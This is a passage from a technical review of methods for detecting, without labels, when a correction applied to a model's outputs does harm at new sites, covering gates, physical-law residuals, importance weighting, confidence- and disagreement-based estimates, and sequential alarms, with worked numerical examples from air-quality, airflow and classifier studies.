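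Two-sample tests also become too sensitive as records grow. With 100,000 independent hours in each set, a gap of 0.006 is significant, and almost any two sites differ by at least that much. Real hours resemble their neighbours, so a test that treats them as independent is even more likely to raise false alarms. Developers therefore need to base the cut-off on how large the gap was at labelled sites where the corrector did harm.

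Unfamiliar inputs are neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. The PurpleAir formula did harm in familiar-looking dust hours but helped in extreme smoke.

### A gate that never fired where it was needed

*LOCATED BUT NOT RELEASABLE* (Xun, 2026) tested a gate of this kind on a small frozen language model. The model reads evidence about invented worlds and predicts what would happen if someone changed one variable. In "confounded" worlds, the correlation in the evidence is misleading, but the model's predictions tend to follow it. The correction adds a vector to the model's internal activations to counter this tendency. The gate compresses the activations to eight numbers and uses logistic regression to estimate whether a world needs the correction.

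Xun calibrated the gate on 40 worlds, nine of which needed the correction. On the validation worlds it raised no false alarms and caught half of the cases that needed correcting. (Xun also describes the gate as never firing in calibration, which is hard to square with that last figure.) The results on new worlds were very different:

| New worlds | Outputs on which the gate fired |
|---|---|
| 50 confounded worlds, where the model needed correction | 0 of 2,400 |
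| 40 ordinary worlds, where it did not | 44 to 47 of 640 (6.9–7.3%), depending on the random seed |

The system therefore returned the uncorrected output in every case it was built to correct. The model's answer had the wrong sign in 25 of the 27 confounded worlds with a negative causal effect.

The 2,400 outputs come from only 50 worlds, so they are not independent tests. Even so, a gate that caught half of such worlds would almost never miss all 50. The false alarms are less surprising, because each validation set had only eight worlds, and a gate that fires on 7% of ordinary worlds has a 56% chance of not firing on any of the eight.

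Xun calls intervention in the ordinary worlds harmful, but the measured damage was slight. The slope relating the model's answers to the true effects fell by about 0.004, well within the limit of 0.05 that Xun had set in advance. A better gate would not have brought the model's constant bias towards the misleading answer down to the target of 0.08. When Xun removed the gate and applied the correction to every case, that bias fell only from 0.38 to 0.26.

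Xun's explanation is that the gate had learned to recognise the unfamiliar worlds in the calibration set rather than the need for a correction. Xun recommends counting how often a gate fires in deployment. This takes no labels, but without them the count is ambiguous, because a gate that never fires may have failed or the base model may be doing well. The consequences of failure depend on what the gate controls. Here, a missed case only lost a possible gain, but if a gate is supposed to block bad corrections, the same failure lets them all through.

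### Unusual corrections

An operator can also compare the typical size of corrections, the share that are positive and their spread at a new site with those in training. Very large corrections suggest extrapolation, as at the station with invalid weather inputs in Trotta's data. If a corrector lowered almost every training output but raises most outputs at the new site, the conditions there were rare in training. An unusually small spread can mean that an input has frozen.

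These checks miss the dust case, where the correction was wrong but normal in size and sign for the raw reading. A small correction can do only limited harm, even when it is wrong.

#### Impossible values

Some corrected outputs are physically impossible, such as negative pollutant concentrations, but the base output could be even further from the truth. A correction helps when the true value is closer to the corrected output than to the base output. If the midpoint between the two outputs is below zero, every possible true concentration is closer to the base output, so the correction must have increased the error.

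At 90% humidity, the PurpleAir formula returns 0.52 times the raw reading minus 1.94. The table shows two low readings in µg/m³.

| Raw reading | Corrected output | Midpoint | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.4 | 1.3 | Helps if the truth is below 1.3 |
| 1 | −1.4 | −0.2 | Harms, whatever the truth |

If a corrector outputs a negative value for a quantity that cannot be negative, an operator can prove harm without a label, although the harm proven this way is small. Replacing the negative value with zero always brings it closer to the truth but also removes the warning, so operators should count the negative values before replacing them.

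Plausible values can still be badly wrong. Poggi, Portier and Thulliez (2026), in *Geographically Weighted Regression for Air Quality Low-Cost Sensor Calibration*, studied nitrogen dioxide sensors in Antwerp. They fitted a regression whose coefficients vary across the city, giving more weight to nearby reference stations, and withheld each of nine stations in turn. Their score, explained variance, has the same formula as the NSE used for rivers, so a negative value means the calibration did worse than always predicting the site's average.

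The score was negative at both industrial sites, at −7% and −21%. Typical errors were 14 and 18 µg/m³, while the fitted coefficients imply average concentrations of about 21 and 26 µg/m³. A reading with an error of that size can still be positive and look normal. A calibration fitted at each site on other days explained 66% of the variance at both, so the sensors were usable. This is a failure to transfer, but it does not meet the definition of harm, because the raw output is an electric current and there is no uncorrected concentration to compare with.

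Poggi and colleagues improved the industrial results without labels from the new site by rescaling each sensor's readings by that sensor's own average and spread. This raised explained variance to 29% and 42% at the two industrial sites and cut the average error over all nine sites from 13.7 to 12.2 µg/m³. But at one suburban site, explained variance fell from 39% to 28%. Rescaling removes differences between devices, but it can also remove a real difference in pollution between sites.

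### Violated physical laws

To check an output against a physical law, rearrange the law so that one side is zero and insert the output. Whatever remains is the residual. In slow-moving air, for example, as much air must enter any small region as leaves it. In two dimensions, with horizontal speed u and vertical speed v, this means

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0

On a grid with 1 m spacing, suppose the horizontal velocity u is 4.8 m/s one cell to the left and 5.2 m/s one cell to the right. Because u rises by 0.2 m/s per metre, the vertical velocity v must fall by 0.2 m/s per metre of height to conserve mass. If a corrector makes v fall by only 0.1 m/s per metre, the residual is 0.1 per second, and more air leaves the cell than enters it.

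Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026), in *NeuroForge*, used this equation and two for momentum to check neural networks that predict airflow around wing sections. For the strongest network they corrected, the rank correlation between a prediction's average residual and its true error was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both rank the predictions identically. They also used the residual to look for the worst tenth of predictions from an average of five networks, with an AUROC of 0.87. This means that a random prediction from the worst tenth had an 87% chance of having a higher residual than a random prediction from the rest, compared with 50% if the residual were uninformative.

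Discarding the 10% of predictions with the highest residuals reduced error about two-thirds as much as would be possible with perfect knowledge of the errors. The check takes about one millisecond, compared with nearly four seconds to make and correct a prediction.

The residual also responds to unfamiliar flows. When the researchers applied a network trained on wings to a cylinder, the residual far from the body was about seven times as high as for wings, after adjusting for wind speed. The predicted flow was visibly wrong, but they had no reference solution to measure the error against. The residual was less reliable on wings at angles outside the training range. A weaker network's residuals had a rank correlation with its errors of only 0.31 before correction and 0.75 after.

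These results concern the size of the error, but a correction is harmful only if it increases the error. Comparing the residual before and after correction can give the wrong answer about harm. In one run, three steps of correction cut the mean squared error in horizontal speed by 42%, from 3.92 to 2.29, while the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.54. An operator who treated a higher residual as a sign of harm would have rejected this correction.

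#### Why the lowest residual can be in the wrong place

The reason is that the true flow does not have a residual of zero. Jabbary and Ghanavati calculate residuals on a coarse grid that cannot resolve the thin layer of air next to the wing, and their equations leave out one turbulence term. Let r* be the residual of the true flow, which they call the floor, and let d be the error in a prediction. For small errors,

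residual ≈ r* + Ld

where L describes how strongly the residual responds to each kind of error. Their theorem follows from this expression. With a single number in place of a whole flow field, a floor of 0.2 and L = 1, the size of the residual is |0.2 + d|:

| Error in the prediction, d | Size of the residual |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 0.2 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

Large errors give large residuals, so residuals are useful for finding bad predictions. Near the truth, the floor (the residual that remains when the prediction is perfect) dominates. Here a perfect prediction has a residual of 0.2, and an algorithm that minimizes the residual will move that prediction to an error of −0.2. When the residual responds more weakly to error, its minimum is further from the truth, at d = −2 for L = 0.1. In the full theorem, the displacement is at most the size of the floor divided by the smallest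 nonzero response in L.

The floor averaged 0.19 over the 200 test flows, while a uniform wind that ignores the wing has a residual of exactly zero. One network's overly smooth predictions had a lower residual than the true flow in 160 of the 200 cases. The theorem does not apply when the true solution satisfies the equations exactly on the chosen grid. Jabbary and Ghanavati cite earlier correctors that worked by reducing the residual under nearly those conditions.

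A residual can still be useful in a gate. Jabbary and Ghanavati tested a gate that accepts a correction only if the residual does not rise, and otherwise halves the correction and tries again. The gate accepted some version of the correction in 99.8% of 600 cases, and the accepted version lowered the true error in 89% of them. Because the corrector had already learned to reduce the error, these figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the gate.

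#### Wrong outputs that obey the law

Some errors leave the residual unchanged. The momentum equations contain only differences in pressure, so adding the same amount to the pressure everywhere has no effect on them. A residual check therefore cannot detect a wrong constant offset in pressure, even though a constant offset is the simplest correction.

*Self-verifying time-resolved multicomponent gas analysis from raw sensor signals* (Zhou, Minami and Yoshikawa, 2026) reports a similar gap in gas sensing. The researchers' network estimates water vapour and ethanol concentrations from a twelve-channel sensor and also reconstructs the sensor's signals. One of the physical laws they use is that the sensor's coating absorbs gas at a rate proportional to how far it is from equilibrium. When they cut out part of a record or spliced in a piece of another, the residuals jumped at the joins.

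Adding an offset to one channel or reducing its sensitivity left the residuals comparatively stable, because the network converted the faulty signal into a physically consistent history. A mismatch between the measured and reconstructed signals did reveal these faults. The estimated concentrations changed only modestly, so this mismatch did not mean the output was badly wrong. Neither the residuals nor the mismatch can detect an old, clean recording played back as new data.

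Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) describe the limit more generally in *MEND*. They study world models, neural networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. Their check uses a second network instead of physical equations. This network learns from real examples which states can follow the current one, and gives a higher score to predictions further from those states. In two simulated navigation tasks, the score separated the more accurate half of predictions from the less accurate half with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.69.

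The same network can move a prediction towards the nearest valid state. These corrections improved more than 98% of predictions in both tasks but reduced the average error by only 6.4% and 3.0%. Alrasheed and colleagues attribute the small reductions to errors that replace one valid state with another. If the model places a robot at a wrong spot in a maze that the robot could have reached, the prediction looks as valid as the true position.

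A correction can obey a physical law exactly and still do harm. Suppose a river model correctly estimates 100 mm of rainfall, 40 mm of evaporation and 60 mm of runoff, and a corrector then adds 10 mm to both rainfall and runoff. The water-balance residual was zero before the correction and is still zero after it, because 110 − 40 − 70 = 0. But the rainfall and runoff estimates are now both 10 mm too high.

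## Estimating harm from confidence and disagreement

Warning signs can show an operator which sites to check first, but to decide whether to switch off a corrector, the operator needs an estimate of its error or, better, of its gain. Several methods derive such an estimate from unlabelled outputs. A helpful correction and a harmful one can leave identical records, so each method has to assume something about how the new setting relates to the old ones.

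### Importance weighting

Reweighting labelled cases to match the inputs in a new setting is usually called importance weighting. In the earlier coastal example, it changed an average gain of 5 into an estimate of −2. The method assumes covariate shift.

With many inputs, nobody can count how often each combination occurs, so developers usually train a classifier to tell training cases from new ones. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives a case an 80% chance of coming from the new setting, that case gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

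If the inputs do not overlap, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a second coastal site has fog:

| Type of hour | Share in training | Share at the new site | Weight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | +6 |
| Humid | 10% | 20% | 2 | −4 |
| Foggy | 0% | 30% | none | −10 |

The true average gain at the site is 3 − 0.8 − 3 = −0.8, so the correction does harm. The training hours cover only the first two terms, which sum to 2.2. Software usually divides this sum by the total weight, here 0.7 per training hour, and so estimates a gain of +3.1.

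An average weight of 0.7 instead of 1 would reveal the gap, but a classifier can mask it by giving large weights to the training hours that most resemble fog. If the operator knows only that the gain in fog lies between −10 and +10, the data place the site's gain between −0.8 and +5.2.

A fault in the data can also break the assumption. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares importance weighting with optimal transport, using a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. Optimal transport pairs each new case with a labelled one and assumes that the recorded inputs changed but the outcomes did not. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1.

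| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault set recorded activity to zero for half of the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was very accurate when behaviour changed. After the fault, it treated active users with a recorded activity of zero as if they had stopped listening, and did worse than assuming no change.

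Leest and colleagues propose copying the observed fault into labelled data, as well as reweighting for changes in the population. In their experiments with simulated faults, treating the fault and the population change separately generally improved the estimates. An operator could test a corrector in the same way. For example, if a PurpleAir sensor's humidity reading sticks at zero when the true humidity is 50%, the national formula returns values about 4 µg/m³ too high. Setting humidity to zero in the labelled data would show how this fault affects the gain.

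### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method that Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimates a classifier's error rate from its confidence. The confidence score can be the highest class probability or a measure of how concentrated the probabilities are. The method has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled cases from the old setting that it did not train on, and record its error rate, say 20%.
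2. Find the confidence below which 20% of those cases fall, say 0.7.
3. Count the unlabelled cases in the new setting with a confidence below 0.7. If 35% of them fall below it, the estimated error rate is 35%.

ATC assumes that the share of cases below the threshold still matches the error rate in the new setting. The low-confidence cases need not be the incorrect ones, as long as the two totals match. A simpler method uses the average confidence as the estimated accuracy, but this requires probabilities calibrated in the new setting, and neural networks often lose calibration there.

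In 2022, Garg and colleagues reported that ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They tested image and text classifiers under artificial corruptions, rebuilt test sets and new subpopulations. Some of the earlier methods fitted a line relating accuracy to a measure of shift. This approach requires labels from several new settings, and it failed on one real shift.

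These results do not show that ATC can recognise a harmful correction. Confidence depends only on the inputs, so ATC cannot detect a change that affects only the labels. More recent tests of learned correctness scores, described below, also show that scores can rank cases usefully but estimate overall accuracy poorly.

### Disagreement and D3M

If several models fit the training data equally well but give different answers in a new setting, the training data did not determine the answer there. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build an alarm called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring).

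**Training.** D3M needs a classifier whose last layer produces a normal distribution for each class's score instead of a single number. A neural network turns each input into features for this layer. Training rewards a high probability for the correct label and penalises score distributions that are far from a standard normal. The classifier predicts the class with the highest average probability.

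**Reference distribution.** The developers draw a batch of cases, with replacement, from held-out data like the training data. For each case, they draw random scores from the last layer, convert them to probabilities and sample a label from those probabilities. They then record the share of the batch in which the sampled label differs from the classifier's prediction. They repeat this sampling 5,000 times for the batch and keep the highest share. Doing this for 1,000 batches gives a reference distribution of maximum disagreement rates.

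During deployment, the operator collects an unlabelled batch of the same size and calculates its maximum disagreement rate in the same way, without needing the training data. If 90% of the reference rates are below 24% and the new batch has a rate of 30%, D3M raises an alarm at a 10% false-alarm level. This level applies to a single batch, so an operator who checked every week would expect about five false alarms a year even if nothing changed.

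Because of the sampling step, D3M's disagreement depends closely on the classifier's confidence. D3M can divide the scores by a constant, the temperature, before it converts them to probabilities. At a temperature of 1, which Nguyen and colleagues used for their hospital records, the chance that a drawn label differs from the prediction is one minus the classifier's confidence. D3M also draws the scores for each case independently. In a batch of 200 cases that all have a confidence of 90%, the average disagreement is therefore 10%, and the highest of 5,000 draws is about 18%. At a confidence of 80%, the highest is about 31%. In this form, D3M mainly detects a fall in confidence, so, like ATC, it can miss confident errors.

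#### What the guarantees cover

D3M's guarantees apply to an idealised version for yes-or-no classification. This version searches all classifiers with low enough training error for the one that disagrees most with the deployed classifier. The proofs assume that each input's true label does not change.

If the highest possible disagreement is greater in the new setting than in the old one, a large enough batch makes detection very likely. Otherwise, the chance of detection can be as low as the false-alarm rate, however large the batch. This can happen when the deployed classifier was already poor in the old setting, because acceptable classifiers then disagree widely even on the old data.

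The guarantee against false alarms covers only shifts in which no acceptable classifier disagrees with the deployed one more often than before. Nguyen and colleagues note that most shifts fail this condition when the class of possible models is very flexible. The guarantee may therefore cover few of the shifts that occur when a large neural network is deployed, even when its accuracy does not drop.

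#### Results on hospital data

Two of the public benchmarks test classifiers on data from hospitals that supplied no training data. One classifier predicts heart disease from patient records, and the other detects cancer in images of lymph-node tissue. Both are known to do worse at the new hospitals, so D3M should raise an alarm. The table shows how often it did.

| Unlabelled cases in the batch | Heart disease | Lymph-node images |
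|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 100% |

For heart disease, the results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50. The averages include only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data, a filter that an operator could also apply. But Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts in question, which an operator facing an unknown shift cannot do.

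Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, a dataset they call GEMINI. The task was to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on patients admitted before 2018 lost little or no performance in later years. D3M raised few alarms, while several methods that only measure the distance between input distributions raised many.

In a second test, the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients over 85 to the deployment data. Performance fell, and D3M raised more alarms as the share of older patients grew.

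This deterioration is a rise in error since training, which is not the same as harm. About 0.8% of the younger patients died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the older ones. A rule that predicted survival for everyone would therefore have almost ten times the error rate in the older group.

### Why models that share an error agree

Suppose two models have errors u + v₁ and u + v₂, where u is the part they share. The difference between their outputs is v₁ − v₂, so the shared error cancels. For example, five sensor calibrations might give 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 µg/m³ when the true concentration in a dust storm is 55 µg/m³. They agree to within 2 µg/m³, but all are at least 44 µg/m³ too low.

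Models often share errors because they learned from the same sites and lack the same inputs. D3M's random draws from the last layer have even more in common, since they all use the same features. If those features omit the information that would reveal a mistake, no draw can recover it.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained language models to predict whether another model's answer to a question was correct. Part of what these predictors learned carried over from one model to another because similar questions are difficult for different models. A model had no advantage in predicting its own correctness. When trained to predict whether Llama3-70B would answer a question correctly, Llama3-70B itself was 77.6% accurate and Qwen2.5-72B was 78.2% accurate.

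When two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which one. If they disagree in 12% of cases, their error rates add up to at least 12%.

### Estimating gain instead of accuracy

The obvious way to estimate gain is to estimate the accuracy of the base and corrected outputs separately and subtract. Small errors in the two estimates can reverse the sign:

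| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base output | 80% | 77% |
| Corrected output | 78% | 79% |
| Gain | −2 points | +2 points |

Each estimate is off by at most three points, but together the errors make harm look like a benefit. Errors that affect both estimates equally cancel out, so if both were ten points too high, the estimated gain would still be correct.

Suppose each estimate has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. If the two errors are independent, a true gain of −2 points looks positive 32% of the time. If their correlation is 0.9, this falls to 7%.

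A corrector can also lower true accuracy while raising ATC's estimate of it. Suppose the base classifier is right but unsure in 5% of cases, and the corrector changes these to confident wrong answers. True accuracy falls by 5 points. If the thresholds and all other cases stay the same, ATC estimates a gain of 5 points, because it counted the original answers as errors and counts the new ones as correct.

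Estimating the gain directly is therefore better. For accuracy, the gain depends only on the answers that the corrector changes. For squared error, the gain is the average of 2ce − c², where c is the correction applied and e is the correction needed. The operator already knows c, so only e has to be estimated.

The corrector's best estimate of e is c. Putting c in place of e gives a gain of c², which is never negative, so a corrector judged by its own predictions never appears to do harm. A second corrector can reveal harm, but only if it doesn't share the first one's error. In the earlier dust example, the PurpleAir formula applied a correction of −6. If a second formula gave −5, the estimated gain would be 2 × 30 − 36 = +24, but the true gain was −504.

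### Gain-guided test-time adaptation

GAIN (Gain-Aware INtervention), a method from *Not Every Correction Helps* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026), estimates gain directly for image classifiers. The base classifier stays frozen. As unlabelled images arrive, GAIN updates a running average of the features for each class, starting from averages that the base classifier supplies. It then proposes new class probabilities for each image based on how close the image's features are to each average.

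A second set of probabilities serves as the evaluator. It uses the same class averages but allows for uncertainty about them, which is greater for classes with little evidence so far. Let s be the base probability of a class, p the proposed probability and r the evaluator's. GAIN estimates the reduction in log loss from adopting the proposal as

estimated gain = sum over classes of r × ln(p/s)

The estimated gain would equal the expected gain if the evaluator's probabilities were correct. Suppose the base classifier gives an image a 60% chance of showing a cat and a 40% chance of showing a dog, while the proposal gives 20% and 80%. The estimated gain is +0.07 if the evaluator gives 35% and 65%, but −0.20 if it gives 50% to each.

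GAIN can also apply part of a correction by blending the base and proposed probabilities. It chooses the strength, between 0 and 1, that minimizes the expected log loss according to the evaluator. In the second case above, the full correction has a negative estimated gain, but GAIN still applies it at a strength of 0.23, which moves the final probabilities to 50% each.

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of setting the strength on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur:

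| Strength of the correction | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 5.4 |
| Full | 58.6% | 11.2 |
| Half, for every image | 59.7% | 8.9 |
| Based on the base classifier's uncertainty | 58.9% | 8.4 |
| Based on disagreement with the proposal | 58.9% | 9.2 |
| Based on estimated gain | 61.9% | 6.0 |

Uncertainty and disagreement did slightly worse than a fixed strength of one half, while estimated gain improved accuracy by another 2.2 points. This supports estimating the benefit of a correction instead of relying on a general sign of error. But these averages do not show how many correct answers the method overturned.

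GAIN assumes that its model of the new features is roughly right. If a class average is wrong, it causes errors in both the proposal and the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues state that the estimate is not a lower bound on the true gain, so an operator cannot treat a positive value as proof that a correction is safe.

### Learned correctness predictors

Developers can also train a separate model to predict whether an output is correct, using labelled cases from other settings. This assumes that mistakes in the new setting show the same signs as mistakes in those settings. Xiao and colleagues found that their predictors transferred well between language models but less well between datasets. On a new dataset, a general predictor matched the accuracy and calibration of one trained there only after it was recalibrated with labelled cases from that dataset, though as little as 5% of the dataset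 was enough.

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026, *CorrectGuard*) tested such predictors without any labels from the new dataset. They studied guardrails, classifiers that flag harmful or manipulative inputs to AI systems. For each of three guardrails, they withheld each of 13 datasets in turn and trained or prompted predictors using the other 12. The most accurate predictors were versions of the language model GPT-5.4 given instructions and ten labelled examples.

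A predictor of this kind can act as a corrector. A guardrail has only two possible answers, so reversing every decision the predictor flags as wrong gives a corrected output. That output is exactly as accurate as the predictor is at judging the original decisions. The study therefore also measures gain in unseen settings. The table gives the most accurate predictor for each guardrail.

| Guardrail | Original accuracy | Accuracy after reversals | Withheld datasets that improved |
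|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

For Qwen3Guard, average accuracy rose by 11 points even though accuracy did not improve on most datasets. Predictors that used less compute were less reliable, and one based on a fine-tuned Llama model lowered average accuracy for two of the three guardrails.

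GPT-5.4 gave only verdicts, but the other predictors also produced probabilities. Their average calibration errors were at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, too large for a useful estimate of a guardrail's overall accuracy. The probabilities were more useful for ranking decisions. An operator who accepted every decision would have an error rate of 33–44%, depending on the guardrail. With the best ranking for each guardrail, the operator could accept the top 24–36% of decisions with an error rate of no more than 10%.

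Faulkner and colleagues used the withheld labels to find these cut-offs. Without those labels, an operator would have to take a cut-off from other datasets, and the error rate might not be the same. Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the scores to select decisions for further checks, not to measure performance.

### Correctors that output numbers

Most physical correctors output a temperature, a flow or a concentration instead of a class. Importance weighting works unchanged for these outputs because it can average any loss or gain.

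ATC needs outputs that are either right or wrong. Developers could count an error above 5 µg/m³ as wrong and use the corrector's uncertainty estimate as the confidence score. ATC would then estimate how often the error exceeds 5 µg/m³, but not the RMSE or the gain. Developers could also adapt D3M to measure how far sampled outputs differ, but D3M's proofs cover only binary classification.

GAIN's class averages have no direct equivalent for numerical outputs, but an evaluator can be used in the same way. If the evaluator predicts that the needed correction averages μ, adding c is expected to reduce squared error by 2cμ − c². Its uncertainty affects the risk of harm but not this expected reduction. With c = 2 and μ = 1.5, the expected reduction is 2. If the needed correction is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, there is still a 31% chance that it is below 1, in which case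 adding c increases the error.

Correctness predictors trained on data from withheld sites could predict gain from the inputs, the base output and the correction. But their predictions may depend on the base model's accuracy at the new site, as in the river study by Frame and colleagues, and that accuracy is unknown without labels.

An independent measurement can help even if it is noisy. Suppose a satellite estimates the same quantity as y + n, where n is its error. Scoring the base and corrected outputs against the satellite gives an average gain of

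true gain + 2 × average(cn)

The satellite's error adds n² to both scores, and that term cancels when the scores are subtracted. The estimated gain is right on average if the satellite's errors average zero and are unrelated to the corrections. It is too high if the satellite is biased in the direction of the correction. For example, if the corrector always adds 2 and the satellite reads 1 too high on average, a true gain of −2 is estimated as +2.

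## Sequential alarms with no labels or few

A corrector may run at a site for years, and its operator will want to know soon after harm begins. Repeating a statistical test every day as data arrive makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. For normally distributed data, a two-sided test at the 5% level has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm when rerun on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches. If the checks never stop, a false alarm is certain eventually.

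One remedy is to divide the allowed false-alarm probability among the checks. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tried giving the k-th check a share of 6/(π²k²), so the shares never add up to more than 1 however many checks there are. The tenth check gets 0.6% of the total and needs very strong evidence to raise an alarm. This wastes data, because successive checks use mostly the same cases and their errors tend to coincide.

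### Confidence sequences

A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment, with at most a 5% chance that any of them ever misses the true value. An ordinary 95% interval limits that chance to 5% only at one sample size fixed in advance. An operator using a confidence sequence can therefore look at the results every hour and stop at any time.

For losses between 0 and 1, one of the simplest lower bounds is

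L_t = m_t − ln(1/δ)/(λt) − λ/8

where m_t is the average loss over the first t cases, δ is the allowed probability of error and λ is a positive number chosen before the data arrive. L_t is a bound on the running risk, the average expected loss over all cases so far.

A gambling argument explains why the bound holds at all times. Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that losses will exceed their expected values. After t cases, the gambler has

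exp(λ × (sum of losses − sum of expected losses) − λ²t/8)

pounds. The term λ²t/8 is large enough that this fortune cannot grow on average. A gambler in such a game has at most a 5% chance of ever turning £1 into £20, and in general at most a chance δ of ever reaching 1/δ pounds. L_t exceeds the running risk only if the fortune has passed 1/δ.

### The alarm rule when labels arrive

Podkopaev and Ramdas compare the lower bound in deployment with an upper bound U on the risk in the source data, the labelled cases from before deployment. Their monitor raises an alarm when

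L_t > U + ε

where ε is the increase in risk that the operator will tolerate. If U has a probability δ_S of being too low and L_t has a probability δ_T of ever being too high, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T.

Suppose a corrected sensor reading has a loss of 1 if it misses the truth by more than 5 µg/m³ and 0 otherwise. The corrector missed in 10% of 1,000 source cases. With δ_S = 0.025, a standard bound adds 0.043, so U is 0.143. A tolerance of 0.05 puts the alarm threshold at 0.193. With δ_T = 0.025 and λ = 0.4, a stream of labelled cases at a new site might give these results:

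| Cases, t | Misses | Average loss | Lower bound, L_t | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 0.280 | 0.046 | No |
| 100 | 29 | 0.290 | 0.148 | No |
| 150 | 45 | 0.300 | 0.189 | No |
| 200 | 61 | 0.305 | 0.209 | Yes |

The average loss is above the threshold from the start, but the monitor raises an alarm only once chance is an unlikely explanation. More elaborate bounds adapt to the variance of the losses. In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that these bounds detected harmful shifts from fewer cases.

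The rule works for any kind of shift, but it requires independent cases, bounded losses and labels, which may arrive late. Hourly readings from one site are rarely independent.

Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and monitored a small neural network's error rate with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits sideways or vertically consistently triggered the alarm, although to a person this looks less damaging than the other two distortions, blurring the digits and drawing a zigzag across them. They also tested a classifier on photographs with three levels of fog, and only the heaviest fog consistently made its prediction sets miss the true label too often.

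They also tested an alarm that looks for any change within the stream. It often missed a harmful shift that was present from the first case, because nothing changed afterwards. At an unseen site, the shift is also present from the first case, so the corrector's monitor needs a reference from outside the stream.

#### Harm that starts late

The running risk is averaged over the whole deployment, so good early performance can hide later harm. Suppose the sensor misses in 10% of its first 1,000 cases and in 30% after that. With the same bound, the alarm would go off about 2,700 cases after the change, compared with fewer than 200 cases into the deployment if the miss rate had been 30% from the start.

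An operator can instead start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of them does. The chance of an eventual false alarm is then no longer limited to δ, but the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases. Guaranteeing an average of at least 10,000 cases requires δ = 0.0001, which makes each bound wider. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-detection method to harmful shifts and finds that the expected detection delay depends inversely on the increase in risk.

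### Replacing labels with estimated errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model trained to predict the first model's error. Such estimates are often poor, so the method uses them only to separate large errors from small ones. It uses labelled source data to choose a cut-off for the true error and another for the estimated error, selecting the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags. During deployment, the monitor counts the cases whose estimated error is above its cut-off.

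Suppose 20% of source cases have large errors. The monitor flags 18% of source cases, made up of 15% with large errors and 3% that are false flags. At a new site it flags 30% of cases. If false flags still make up at most 3% of all cases there, at least 27% must have large errors, above the 20% at the source. The real test also subtracts margins for sampling error.

The method assumes that false flags make up no larger a share of all cases in deployment than in the source data. If so, the probability of ever raising a false alarm has the same kind of limit as before. When the researchers checked the assumption with labels, it held only about half the time, though when it failed, the share in deployment was often less than one percentage point higher than in the source data.

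Amoukou and colleagues prefer a more sensitive version that compares the 27% with the 15% of source cases that were both flagged and wrong. This version can raise an alarm even if large errors have not become more common. For example, if large errors stayed at 20% at the new site but the error estimator caught all of them, the flagged errors would rise from 15% to 20%.

They tested this version on US census data. For each state, they trained a model on 2014 records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then ran it on 2014 to 2018 data from the other states and Puerto Rico. They counted any rise in error as harmful.

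| | Calibrated cut-offs | Average estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful shifts detected | 48% | 1% |
| False alarms, as a share of alarms | 1.9% | 19% |
| Mean detection time (shift at case 3,300) | 3,727 | 4,945 |

The cut-offs clearly improve on averaging the estimated errors. Still, the method missed about half of the harmful shifts to new places and years. When it did detect a shift, it typically took about 430 cases after the shift to do so.

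On health-survey data, Amoukou and colleagues also compared their method with Detectron, an alarm based on disagreement between models. With 3,000 new cases, Detectron caught 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their method caught 63%, and 2% of its alarms were false. Detectron analyses a whole batch at once, so it was not designed for continuous monitoring.

The guarantee limits false alarms but does not limit how often the alarm misses harm. In the earlier mountain-pass example, an alarm that uses no labels and has at most a 5% chance of going off in the helpful world has the same chance of going off in the harmful one.

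### Monitoring a model that keeps adapting

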